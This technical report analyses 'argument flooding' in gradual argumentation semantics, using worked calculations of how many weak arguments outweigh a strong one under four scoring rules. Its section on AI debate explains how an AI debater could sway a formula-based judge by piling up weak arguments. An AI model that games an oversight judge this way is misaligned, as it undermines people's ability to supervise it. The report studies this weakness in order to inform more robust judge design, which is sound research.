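# Argument flooding: how strategic debaters can manipulate cumulative strength scores

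## Argument graphs, strength scores and what flooding is

Argument flooding is the tactic of making many weak arguments to win a dispute by their number. Human debaters have long used versions of it. It has a more exact form in computational argumentation, a branch of AI research that represents a dispute as a network of arguments and calculates from the network how well each argument holds up. Some of the calculation rules let weak arguments add up, so that enough of them count as much as a strong one. A debater who can easily produce weak arguments may then win without a good one, and language models make it very easy to produce text.

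### Accepted or rejected

The network is a graph in which each argument is a point, and an arrow from one point to another marks an attack or, in some versions, a support. Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, the field's standard starting point, uses graphs that contain only attacks. The arguments in these graphs have no inner structure or weight, so all that matters is which arguments attack which.

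Dung's opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first man says that his opponent's government is blocking negotiations because it does not recognise his own. The opponent answers that neither government recognises the other. The first man replies that the opponent's government is a terrorist government, which would justify his own government's refusal to recognise it. Nobody attacks this last argument, so it stands. Because it defeats the opponent's answer, the opening accusation stands as well.

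In general, a cautious reasoner accepts every argument that has no attacker, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Dung calls the resulting set the grounded extension. It can be empty. For example, "Nixon is a pacifist, since he is a Quaker" and "Nixon is no pacifist, since he is a Republican" attack each other, so the cautious reasoner accepts neither. A bolder reasoner may take a side, as long as the arguments on that side do not attack one another and together attack every outside argument that attacks any of them. Dung calls the largest such sets preferred extensions, and the Nixon case has two, with one argument each.

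The cautious procedure rejects a claim that has even one unanswered attacker, and ninety-nine more make no difference. It also has no intermediate grade for an argument that is fairly good. In *Graduality in Argumentation*, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005) set out to replace the split between selected and non-selected arguments with a finer grading. Online debate platforms are one practical reason to do so, since two grades sort a very large number of arguments only coarsely.

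### Base scores and final strengths

The finer grading starts by giving every argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. Its final strength takes them into account and can be lower or higher. A gradual semantics is a rule that computes every final strength from the base scores and the graph. *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2018) combines arguments, attacks, supports and base scores in a general framework. Dung's graphs are the special case in which there are no supports and every argument has the highest base score.

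A base score means different things in different applications. *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* (Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, 2017) lists several readings from earlier work: the probability of the argument, the certainty of its premises, the votes users have given it, and the trustworthiness of its source. The arithmetic that follows is the same for all of them.

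The simplest rule adds the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) uses this rule in its examples, with strengths that can exceed 1. In one, an argument for buying a commodity starts at 1 and an argument for selling it starts at 5. A third argument, with strength 1, supports buying and attacks selling, which raises buying to 2 and lowers selling to 4. A new attacker with strength 3 then lowers selling to 1, below buying. Three new attackers with strength 1 each would have had the same effect.

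A less crude rule, and the one that most of the worked numbers below rely on, is the weighted h-categoriser:

final strength = base score / (1 + sum of the attackers' final strengths)

Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter proposed the original in 2001. As Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex describe it, that version gave every unattacked argument the value 1 and did not allow arguments to attack each other in a circle. Amgoud and colleagues extended it to allow any base scores and any pattern of attacks. The extended version does not include supports, but an argument can still help a claim by attacking one of the claim's attackers.

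Suppose a town council is considering a proposal to close the high street to cars, and the proposal has a base score of 0.6. One objection is that shops would lose trade (0.8). Another is that buses would need a longer route (0.5). Somebody replies to the first objection that shops in a neighbouring town did better after a closure (0.6). The calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers, because their final strengths equal their base scores, and works towards the proposal.

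| Argument | Base score | Attackers | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring town's shops did better | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| Buses need a longer route | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| Shops would lose trade | 0.8 | neighbouring town | 0.8 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.5 |
| Close the high street | 0.6 | shops, buses | 0.6 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.3 |

Without the evidence from the neighbouring town, the proposal's final score would have been 0.6 / 2.3, or about 0.26, so answering the shopkeepers raised it by 0.04. On the same graph, Dung's procedure accepts the point about the buses because nobody has answered it, and therefore rejects the proposal outright, however small the detour.

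When arguments attack each other in a circle, each final strength depends on the others, so we start from the base scores and apply the formula repeatedly. For the two arguments about Nixon, which have base scores of 1, both strengths go 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.6 and converge to 0.618. Amgoud and colleagues prove that this process always converges and that only one set of final strengths satisfies the formula.

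They also show that the h-categoriser has two properties relevant to flooding. The first, which they call resilience, is that an argument with a positive base score never falls to 0. The second, which they call counting, is that each further attacker with nonzero strength lowers its target's strength. This second property makes the h-categoriser a counting rule and makes flooding possible. Other semantics treat additional attackers differently. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) considers the h-categoriser alongside a rule based only on the strongest attacker and another that favours the number of attackers over their quality.

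### What counts as a flood

A flood is a large number of low-strength arguments that someone puts forward to move a score through quantity. This report's standard example is an invented claim with a base score of 0.5. One opponent has a single attacking argument with a strength of 0.9. Another has no argument that strong and files 100 attacking arguments with a strength of 0.05 each. Nobody has answered any of these arguments.

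| Attackers present | Sum of strengths | Final strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 |
| one weak attacker | 0.05 | 0.476 |
| the strong attacker | 0.9 | 0.263 |
| the flood of 100 | 5 | 0.083 |
| the strong attacker and the flood | 5.9 | 0.072 |

A single weak attacker barely lowers the claim's score, but a hundred of them lower it far more than the strong attacker does. Once the hundred are in place, adding the strong one lowers the score only from 0.083 to 0.072. This arithmetic from the formula does not show that any real judge would give a poor argument 0.05 rather than 0, and the effect of flooding depends heavily on that difference.

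A long case made of good arguments can look much like a flood. *Gish gallop*, an entry on a website about word origins, mentions a debating tactic called squid ink, in which a speaker makes a torrent of points that are all accurate and relevant. This may be hard on an opponent with little time, but it is not a flood, because each point would carry weight alone. The h-categoriser can still give the claim the same score in both cases, since ten attackers of strength 0.5 also add up to 5 and leave the claim at 0.083. The scores differ only when most of the attackers are removed. With one attacker left, the claim rises to 0.33 against the good case and to 0.476 against the flood.

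A single very long argument also isn't a flood, because it is only one point in the graph. No attacker can have a strength above 1, so under the h-categoriser it can at most halve its target's strength. Its length may impress whoever sets its base score, but that score is capped. However, it is hard to say where one argument ends and the next begins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in their work on AI debate, remark that long arguments are mostly long because they contain many different arguments and subarguments. Whoever divides the text into points therefore has some power over whether it enters the graph as one attacker or as fifty.

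Many arguments for the same side can also reflect honest agreement. Amgoud and colleagues imagine a debate about who is the best YouTuber, in which each viewer who follows one candidate and not the other supplies an argument. They consider simple counting a good strategy there, at least as a first step, since a large following is part of what people value in a YouTuber. The number of arguments is informative in this case because the viewers made up their own minds. In a flood, one party chooses the number, so it reflects only how much that party was willing to write. The graphs in the two cases may be identical, so a judge who wants to treat them differently has to know where the arguments came from.

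### The gallop and fast delivery

The best-known human forerunner is the "Gish gallop", named after Duane Gish, an American creationist who often challenged biologists to public debates about evolution. According to Scientific American (2024), Eugenie Scott, the founding director of the National Center for Science Education, coined the term in 1994 for his habit of talking fast and confidently while bombarding opponents with falsehoods and irrelevant points. The format helped him because it could give the creationist 45 minutes or an hour without interruption. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) warned scientists against such events, writing that debates in which a well-prepared supporter of evolution got the better of a creationist were rare.

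Scott later defined the gallop as pouring out information, accurate or not, that the opponent cannot possibly refute in the time available. NCSE, her former organisation, reported this definition in 2023. The gallop relies on limited time because a bad point takes longer to refute than to assert, so the audience leaves with most of the points unanswered. A flood aimed at a score can distort it even without a time limit, because the weak arguments enter the sum as soon as they are in the graph.

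Competitive debate has a similar tactic called spreading, a blend of "speed" and "reading". Speakers talk extremely fast to fit in more arguments than the other side can answer. It works because judges often penalise a team for leaving an argument unanswered, which is an easy criterion to apply. Spreading developed in policy debate, an American form of the competition, and dominated the US school circuit in the 1990s. By the early 2000s debaters were arguing about the practice, and some called it exclusionary. The logic of spreading is closer to Dung's procedure than to the h-categoriser, because the weak arguments do not have to add up. Only one has to go unanswered, and each extra argument raises the chance of that.

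### Debate between AI systems

AI debate was first proposed as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Later experiments often used a weaker language model as the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate,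 while the results for weaker AI judges were mixed. The word limit was there to hold the human judges' attention, since the debaters could have produced another hundred words, or another hundred arguments, with almost no extra effort.

Irving and colleagues expected good debaters to follow a single line of argument, with each statement answering the one before. In their account, an agent that switches to a new line admits defeat. Debates can then stay short, because one path through the possible arguments, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about all the rest. But this expectation depends on a judge who treats a switch as a defeat, or on rules that restrict what the debaters may submit. A judge that runs the h-categoriser over everything it receives rewards piling up arguments instead, because a new attacker never hurts the debater who submits it and always lowers the claim's score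 a little.

The judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues instead read the transcript, chose one of two statements and reported a confidence from 0 to 100, without scoring any argument separately. Finding out whether many weak arguments would sway such a judge would take experiments on readers. If a judge scores each argument and applies the formula, the 100 arguments in the flood only need base scores above zero to have an effect, and the size of that effect can be calculated.

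## How many weak arguments outweigh a strong one

Most gradual semantics work in two steps, as Potyka explains in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (2019), drawing on earlier work by Mossakowski and Neuhaus. An aggregation step combines all of an argument's attackers and supporters into a single number, and an influence step uses that number to raise or lower the argument's strength from its base score. Two sets of attackers that produce the same number in the aggregation step therefore weaken a claim equally, whatever influence formula follows. This means the aggregation step alone fixes the break-even count, which is the number of weak arguments that have the same effect as one given strong argument. The influence step determines how far the claim's strength falls and whether there is a limit to that fall.

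### Four counting rules

The claim still has a base score of 0.5 and faces either one attacker of strength 0.9 or a hundred attackers of strength 0.05. The h-categoriser lowers its score to 0.263 in the first case and 0.083 in the second. Eighteen weak attackers have a combined strength of 0.9, so they lower the score exactly as much as the strong one does, and nineteen lower it more. Each additional weak attacker lowers the score by less than the one before. The first 20 halve the score, the next 40 halve it again, and a third halving takes another 80.

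The quadratic energy model, which Potyka proposed in 2018, also adds up strengths but has room for supporters. Let E be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths. Then:

if E is negative: final strength = base score / (1 + E²)

if E is positive: final strength = 1 − (1 − base score) / (1 + E²)

Squaring makes numbers below 1 smaller and numbers above 1 larger, so the model lowers the claim's strength less than the h-categoriser does in a small flood and more in a large one. The crossover is at 20 attackers of strength 0.05, where the sum reaches 1. The first weak attacker lowers the claim's strength by little more than 0.001, while the twelfth lowers it by 0.016, the most of any. The strong attacker leaves the claim at 0.276, and the flood leaves it at 0.019.

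The part of this formula for supporters is misprinted in Potyka's 2019 table, which has "base score" where it should have "1 − base score". Kampik, Potyka and colleagues corrected the misprint in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024). The two versions agree for a claim that starts at 0.5, but if a claim starts at 0.1, the misprinted version keeps its score below 0.2 however many supporters it has, while the correct version lets it approach 1.

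Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, use the same E in a different influence step, which gives the Euler-based semantics:

final strength = 1 − (1 − base score²) / (1 + base score × e^E)

Here e is Euler's number, about 2.718. The break-even count is again 18, because the formula depends on the attackers only through their sum. The claim's score falls much less, though, to 0.377 under the strong attacker and 0.253 under the flood. As the number of attackers grows, e^E approaches 0 and the score approaches 1 − (1 − base score²), which is the base score squared. For a claim that starts at 0.5, this floor is 0.25, so a hundred weak attackers already lower the score nearly as far as any number of them could.

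DF-QuAD does not add strengths. Rago and three colleagues proposed it in 2016 for decision support, and Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, set out its definition. It combines the attackers' strengths s₁ to sₙ into an attack total:

attack total = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

This is the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. The rule computes a support total in the same way and then compares the two:

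if the attack total is larger: final strength = base score × (1 − (attack total − support total))

if the support total is larger: final strength = base score + (1 − base score) × (support total − attack total)

When a claim has no supporters, each attacker removes a fixed share of the remaining score. The attacker of strength 0.9 removes 90%, reducing the score from 0.5 to 0.05. Each weak attacker removes 5%, so a hundred of them leave 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003. The weak attackers match the strong one when 0.95ⁿ = 0.1, which gives n ≈ 44.9, so 45 of them are enough to outweigh it.

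The DF in DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free", because it removes a jump in the older QuAD rule. QuAD scored attackers and supporters separately and averaged the two scores whenever a claim had both. A claim that the flood had reduced to 0.003 would therefore have jumped to about 0.25 as soon as somebody added one supporter of strength 0.01.

The table gives the claim's final strength in each case, calculated from the published formulas. None of the papers reports this test.

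| Rule | One attacker of 0.9 | 100 attackers of 0.05 | Break-even count | Lowest value a flood can approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser | 0.263 | 0.083 | 18 | 0 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.276 | 0.019 | 18 | 0 |
| Euler-based | 0.377 | 0.253 | 18 | 0.25 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.05 | 0.003 | 45 | 0 |

### What the break-even count measures

DF-QuAD's count of 45 is high because the strong attacker does so much damage under this rule that it takes many weak ones to match it. The high count doesn't mean that DF-QuAD protects the claim from flooding. Eighteen weak attackers lower the claim's score to 0.20 under DF-QuAD, compared with 0.26 under the h-categoriser, 0.28 under quadratic energy and 0.38 under the Euler-based semantics. Fourteen halve the score under DF-QuAD, while it takes 20 under the h-categoriser and quadratic energy, and the score never quite halves under the Euler-based semantics.

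The break-even count measures how many weak arguments a debater must write to make up for lacking a strong one. It depends on how strong the missing argument would have been, and adding strengths gives very different results from multiplying them. The next table keeps the strength of each weak attacker at 0.05 and varies that of the strong one.

| Strength of the strong attacker | Weak attackers needed when strengths are added | Weak attackers needed under DF-QuAD |
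|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 90 |
| 1 | 20 | no number is enough |

Under the three rules that add, raising an argument's strength from 0.9 to 1 has the same effect as adding two weak arguments, and so does raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. Under DF-QuAD, improvements near the top of the scale matter far more. An attacker of strength 0.99 leaves a claim with a tenth of the strength that an attacker of strength 0.9 leaves, and an attacker of strength 1 reduces an unsupported claim to exactly 0. A flood of weaker arguments can get close to 0 but never reach it. In exchange, DF-QuAD gives up the resilience that the h-categoriser has. A judge who often meets decisive objections might accept that trade-off, since the other three rules treat 20 arguments of strength 0.05 as equal to one of strength 1.

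The strength of the weak arguments matters just as much. If the judge gives them 0.01 instead of 0.05, the number needed to match an attacker of 0.9 rises from 18 to 90 under the adding rules and from 45 to 230 under DF-QuAD. At 0.1, the numbers fall to 9 and 22. The difference between 0.05 and 0.1 is well within the error of most people's ratings. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) starts from the observation that people often struggle to give an exact value for an argument's strength. So a judge who rates weak arguments slightly too high can halve the number that a flood requires.

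The claim's base score does not affect any of these counts. The strong attacker and its weak replacements are added to the same total, so they are interchangeable whether the claim starts at 0.2 or 0.8, even when it has other attackers and supporters.

### Open-mindedness

Under three of the four rules, a large enough flood takes an unsupported claim as close to 0 as the flooder wants. This is deliberate, because a base score is only an initial estimate. Potyka thinks a semantics should be able to move an argument's strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 given enough evidence against or for it, and he calls such a semantics open-minded. In *Open-mindedness of gradual argumentation semantics* (2019), he refined the definition and applied it to nine approaches from the literature.

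One of his examples shows what goes wrong without the property. A claim has a base score of 0.9, and each of its attackers has strength 0.9. Under quadratic energy, one attacker lowers the claim to about 0.5 and ten lower it to about 0.01. Under the Euler-based semantics, one attacker lowers it to about 0.86, and either ten or a hundred lower it to about 0.81. That floor is the base score squared, so even a hundred strong objections lower the claim's score by only a tenth. The floor protects bad claims from refutation as much as it protects good claims from flooding.

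Probability theory offers a good reason to let weak arguments add up. A small piece of independent evidence shifts the odds of a claim by a small factor, and the factors multiply. Potyka and Booth (2024), in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, include among the existing rules a semantics with just this form, which Potyka derived from neural networks. Its formula, written in terms of odds, is:

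final odds = base odds × e^E

An attacker of strength 0.05 divides the odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05. A hundred of them divide the odds by e^5, or about 148. The strong attacker lowers a claim from 0.5 to 0.289, while the hundred weak ones lower it to 0.007. The break-even count is again 18. If the hundred arguments were independent observations, each slightly more likely when the claim is false, 0.007 would be about right, and a juror who ignored them all because none was impressive alone would be making a mistake.

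The formula treats a hundred arguments that one debater wrote to flood the debate the same as a hundred separate observations. Under Potyka and Booth's formal definition of open-mindedness, a claim's strength must approach 0 as more and more undefeated attackers with a base score of 1 are added. If a rule adds strengths and meets this requirement, attackers with a base score of 0.05 will also drive the claim towards 0, but it takes 20 times as many of them, or 100 times as many if their base score is 0.01.

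Potyka and Booth also point out that under the existing open-minded rules, a large number of very weak arguments can make another argument very strong or very weak. For example, if many film reviewers write that the acting was okay, their remarks should not add up to the conclusion that the acting was great. Their other example is truth discovery, the task of working out which sources to trust and which of their claims to believe. Here too, they want enough good evidence to be able to overturn a starting belief, but they also want the trustworthiness of a claim's sources to limit how believable it can be.

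The film example and the probability argument can both be right, because the strength of an argument means something different in each. A hundred reviewers who find the acting okay are excellent evidence that it was okay. Adding the numbers attached to their remarks makes no sense if each number is a grade for the acting, but may be exactly right if each is the weight of a piece of evidence for some further claim. In applications that take base scores from user ratings or the reputation of a source, it is usually unsettled which of these the scores represent.

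Potyka and Booth go on to construct a rule that is open-minded but still limits the attackers' effect by the strength of the strongest one. A judge can therefore be open-minded without being forced to give in to weak arguments. The vulnerability comes from combining open-mindedness with addition.

Designers also have a technical reason not to make every rule as responsive as possible. When arguments attack or support each other in a circle, the repeated calculation can fail to settle under some rules. Potyka gives an example with two arguments, starting at 0.9 and 0.1, that attack themselves and support each other. Under both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, their strengths end up alternating between the same two states. Rules that change strengths less are more certain to settle, and they also weaken the effect of a flood. All the guarantees of settling that Potyka knew of for circular graphs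 came with a loss of open-mindedness. Updating the strengths gradually, instead of in full steps, makes both rules settle in his example without making them less responsive. Five years later, Potyka and Booth still knew of no case where the gradual method fails, but they had no proof that it always works.

Flooding has hardly been a practical concern for most of this research. According to *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies gradual semantics to discussions on the online forum ChangeMyView, earlier work mostly used controlled, synthetic settings with hand-curated argument graphs. Someone building a graph by hand is unlikely to add a hundred worthless attackers. When the arguments come from a forum or an AI debater, people who may want to win control the number of attackers.

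### Flooding in support of a claim

A debater can also flood in support of a claim, except under the h-categoriser, which only handles attacks. Quadratic energy and DF-QuAD treat support and attack symmetrically. A hundred supporters of strength 0.05 raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.981 under quadratic energy and to 0.997 under DF-QuAD, while a hundred attackers of the same strength lower it to 0.019 and 0.003 respectively.

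Under the Euler-based semantics, by contrast, attackers cannot lower a claim below the square of its base score, but supporters can raise it arbitrarily close to 1. As supporters are added, e^E grows without limit, so the fraction in the formula approaches 0 and the final strength approaches 1. The hundred weak supporters raise the claim from 0.5 to 0.990, a gain of 0.49, whereas a hundred weak attackers lower it by only 0.247. Potyka had noticed the same imbalance in a smaller example, where one supporter of strength 0.8 raises a claim from 0.5 to 0.65, while one attacker of strength 0.8 lowers it only to 0.39.

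The imbalance between support and attack is greatest for claims with low base scores. Attackers can remove at most base score × (1 − base score), while supporters can add up to 1 − base score. A claim that starts at 0.9 can lose 0.09 or gain almost 0.1, but one that starts at 0.2 can lose 0.16 or gain almost 0.8. If two rival claims both start at 0.5 and the judge uses this rule, a debater with a hundred weak arguments to use on a single claim does better to support her own than to attack her opponent's.

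This result is odd given Amgoud and Ben-Naim's aims. They argue that an argument is like a chain, because attacking one link can break it but supporting one link doesn't make the whole chain strong. They conclude that support should never take precedence over attack. Their Franklin principle formalizes this by requiring that a supporter never count for more than an attacker of equal strength. The Euler-based semantics satisfies the principle because an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out in E. But the principle compares arguments in pairs, so it doesn't limit the effect of a hundred arguments left over on one side.

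Amgoud and Ben-Naim worried that support could strengthen an argument too much. Their example is the argument "Tweety needs fuel, since it flies like planes", supported by a second argument that Tweety flies because it is a bird. The second argument is sound, but the first is still absurd. Under DF-QuAD, a supporter of strength 0.99 raises an argument from 0.1 to 0.991, which they call a big jump. The same supporter raises it only to 0.22 under the Euler-based semantics, but 90 supporters of strength 0.05 each raise it to 0.90 under those same semantics.

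The journal version of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's work adds a principle called inertia, which limits big jumps by requiring that a new supporter close no more than half of the gap between an argument's strength and 1. It also replaces e with 2 in the formula, which makes the rule slightly less responsive. The absurd argument now needs 130 weak supporters to reach 0.9, but the break-even count against a supporter of strength 0.9 is still 18. Amgoud and Ben-Naim acknowledge that inertia restricts only a single supporter and does not prevent several together from making a weak argument very strong. Their version of resilience doesn't prevent this either, because it only keeps an argument with a base score below 1 from reaching exactly 1.

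Potyka notes that an argument that starts at exactly 0 or exactly 1 never changes strength under the Euler-based semantics. If a judge rates the argument about Tweety's fuel at 0, no number of supporters can raise it. By contrast, a hundred supporters of strength 0.05 would raise it to 0.96 under quadratic energy and to 0.99 under DF-QuAD.

### Saturation in DF-QuAD

DF-QuAD gives an unsupported claim the least protection of the four rules, but a good supporter protects it better. Suppose one argument of strength 0.9 supports the claim before the flood arrives. The support total is then 0.9, and the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The flood's attack total is 0.994, which exceeds the support total by only 0.094, so the claim ends at 0.5 × (1 − 0.094), or about 0.45.

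| Rule | Claim with one supporter of 0.9 | The same claim after the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic energy | 0.724 | 0.028 |
| Euler-based | 0.664 | 0.256 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.95 | 0.453 |

Under quadratic energy, the supporter's 0.9 offsets only a small part of the attackers' total of 5. Under DF-QuAD, neither total can exceed 1, so the flood can do little more than cancel the supporter. The first 45 weak attackers bring the claim from 0.95 back to its base score of 0.5, and the remaining 55 lower it by less than 0.05. No number of weak attackers could push it below 0.45. In general, attackers under DF-QuAD cannot push a claim below its base score multiplied by its support total. For a claim with no supporters, this limit is 0.

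Potyka describes this as saturation. Once an attacker with strength 1 is present, the attack total is already 1 and further attackers have no effect. A large flood of weak attackers also brings the attack total close to 1, and a few good supporters do the same for the support total. When both totals are close to 1, they nearly cancel and the claim returns to roughly its starting score, whatever the quality of the arguments. For example, three supporters of strength 0.9 have a support total of 0.999. Against the flood's 0.994, they leave the claim at 0.502, almost exactly the score it would have with no arguments. Under DF-QuAD, a flooder who cannot destroy a well-supported claim can therefore still cancel almost everything its good supporters contributed.

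The limit on the flood also explains a disagreement about whether DF-QuAD is open-minded. In 2019 Potyka classified it as open-minded because its influence step can reach both ends of the scale. Potyka and Booth later classified it as not open-minded because the range of the aggregation step depends on the arguments on the other side. If a claim has one attacker of strength 0.5, for example, no number of supporters can make the difference between the totals larger than 0.5. The later classification fits the calculations above, since a claim without supporters can fall all the way to 0, but a single supporter of positive strength keeps it above 0.

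Potyka and Booth also state that DF-QuAD has a property they call relative conservativeness, which would make it nearly immune to flooding. The property limits how far a claim can move by the strength of its strongest attacker or supporter. For a claim at 0.5 and attackers of strength 0.05, their version of the limit for DF-QuAD would stop the fall at 0.475. The proof appears to contain a reversed inequality. It needs the attack total to be no larger than the strongest attacker, but combining attackers always gives a total at least as large as the strongest. Two attackers of strength 0.5, for example, have a total of 0.75. A hundred attackers of strength 0.05 have a total of 0.994, which lowers a claim with no supporters from 0.5 to 0.003, far below the supposed limit of 0.475.

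## Where a flood is placed and what it costs to answer

As Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022) observe in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, most real debates form a tree. The disputed claim is the root, and every other argument replies to exactly one argument. A debater with a hundred weak arguments can use them to attack or support the claim directly or attach them anywhere else in the tree, and her opponent can reply to them.

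### Burying the opponent's best argument

Suppose the flooder is defending the claim, which has a base score of 0.5. Under the h-categoriser, the attacker of strength 0.9 has lowered the claim's strength to 0.263. She aims her hundred arguments of strength 0.05 at that attacker. Its strength falls to 0.9 / (1 + 5) = 0.15, and the claim's rises to 0.5 / 1.15, or 0.435. A thousand such arguments would bring the claim to 0.491. No number of them could lift it above 0.5, because the h-categoriser never makes an argument stronger than its base score.

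The same hundred arguments have more effect when they attack a claim than when they attack its strong attacker. They lower an unattacked claim by 0.417, but flooding the strong attacker raises the claim it attacks by only 0.172. The difference can decide a contest between two rival claims that both start at 0.5. If only the flooder's own claim faces the strong attacker, she trails by 0.263 to 0.5. Flooding the attacker leaves her slightly behind, at 0.435 to 0.5, while flooding the rival claim puts her ahead, at 0.263 to 0.083. Each further argument against the same target has less effect than the one before, so she does best by splitting the flood. Aiming about 40 arguments at the attacker and 60 at the rival claim gives 0.385 to 0.125.

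The result depends heavily on the scoring rule. All the figures in this comparison are derived from the published formulas, not from experiments.

| Rule | Strong attacker after the flood | Claim before the flood | Claim after the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser | 0.15 | 0.263 | 0.435 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.035 | 0.276 | 0.499 |
| Euler-based | 0.811 | 0.377 | 0.386 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.497 |

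Under quadratic energy and DF-QuAD, the flood reduces the strong attacker's strength almost to zero. Under the Euler-based semantics, it does little to a good objection, because an argument that starts at 0.9 cannot fall below 0.81.

A debater who relies on one strong objection is more vulnerable to flooding than one who files many weak objections with the same combined effect. Under the h-categoriser, the break-even count is 18, meaning that 18 weak attackers lower the claim as much as the strong one. If the claim's defender files 90 weak replies against the strong attacker, the claim recovers to 0.430. If she spreads them over the 18 weak attackers, five to each, every attacker keeps a strength of 0.04 and the claim recovers only to 0.291.

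Floods further from the claim have less effect. Suppose a rebuttal of strength 0.9 answers the strong attacker and brings the claim back up to 0.339. If the attacker's side floods that rebuttal with a hundred arguments, the claim falls to 0.280. The same hundred arguments aimed directly at the claim would lower it to 0.077. A flooder who can choose therefore attacks the claim itself, and goes deeper in the tree mainly when defending it.

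### Refuted arguments that still count

The obvious defence against a flood is to answer it. Suppose an honest debater writes a separate rebuttal to each of the hundred weak attackers, and each rebuttal has a strength of 0.9, equal to the best argument in the debate. Under the h-categoriser, each weak attacker falls from 0.05 to 0.05 / 1.9, or about 0.026. The hundred attackers still add up to 2.63, so the claim recovers from 0.083 to only 0.138.

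| Rule | Claim after the flood | After 100 rebuttals of strength 0.9 | After 100 rebuttals of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser | 0.083 | 0.138 | 0.143 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.019 | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Euler-based | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.295 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.003 | 0.303 | 0.5 |

The cause is resilience, which keeps the strength of every refuted argument above 0. Under the h-categoriser, a single rebuttal can remove at most half of its target's strength, and further rebuttals weaken the target only slowly. To bring the claim back to 0.45, the honest debater would need 49 rebuttals of strength 0.9 for every weak attacker, or 4,900 in all.

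Amgoud and colleagues defend resilience with debates about capital punishment and abortion, where no formal rule lets one argument completely defeat another, and they call the property optional. Resilience suits such debates but works badly against a flood of factual errors, because once someone has shown that a quoted figure does not exist, a judge has no reason to give the point even half its original weight. DF-QuAD allows a decisive rebuttal, so the claim recovers fully if all the rebuttals have strength 1. But the rebuttals must be nearly certain, since the claim recovers only to 0.303 with rebuttals of strength 0.9 and to 0.04 with rebuttals of strength 0.5.

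Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues prove that, under the h-categoriser, attaching a tree of arguments to one of the claim's attackers always raises the claim's strength, and attaching one to a defender always lowers it, whatever the tree's structure. A tree attached to the claim itself also always lowers the claim's strength, because the argument at the top of the tree keeps some strength. A weak attacker, together with all the rebuttals it provokes and all the replies to those, is such a tree, so the claim ends up weaker than if the flooder had said nothing, whatever the honest debater writes beneath the attacker.

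The flooder can also replace the strength she loses by adding more weak arguments. Each rebuttal of strength 0.9 removes 0.024 from the attackers' total, and each new weak argument adds 0.05. She therefore needs 48 new weak arguments to offset all 100 rebuttals, compared with 91 under DF-QuAD.

Answering point by point is thus a poor use of an honest debater's time under a resilient counting rule. Rebutting a single strong attacker raises the claim's strength by 0.076, from 0.263 to 0.339, which is more than all hundred rebuttals to the flood add together. If the rules allow one argument to attack many others, she can write a general reply, for example that all hundred points rest on the same discredited source. This single argument brings the claim to 0.138 but leaves the flood with half its strength. Persuading the judge to give the weak arguments a base score of 0 works much better, because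 it removes them from the sum. She can also flood the opponent's claim in return, but a rule that makes this the best reply gives honest debaters a reason to argue dishonestly.

### Three prices

Whether flooding is worthwhile depends on how much effort arguments take. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014), a study of what happens when a debate gains an argument, describes a 2004 strategy by Anthony Hunter that selects arguments to fit the speaker's goals as well as possible at the lowest cost. For a flood, it helps to distinguish the effort a debater spends producing an argument from the effort her opponent spends refuting it and the effort the judge spends reading it.

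The following simple model measures every price as a fraction of the stake, meaning what it would be worth to the flooder to bring the claim's score from 1 down to 0. The claim starts at 0.5 and the weak arguments have strength 0.05. The first one lowers the claim by 0.024 under the h-categoriser, so flooding doesn't pay if producing a weak argument costs more than that. Below that price, she keeps writing until the next argument would cost more than it achieves. For the h-categoriser this happens at about:

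number of arguments = (√(0.5 × 0.05 / price) − 1) / 0.05

| Price of producing one weak argument | Number worth filing, h-categoriser | Total spent | Claim's final score | Number worth filing, DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.313 | 18 |
| 0.001 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 296 | 0.03 | 0.032 | 108 |
| 0.00001 | 980 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 153 |

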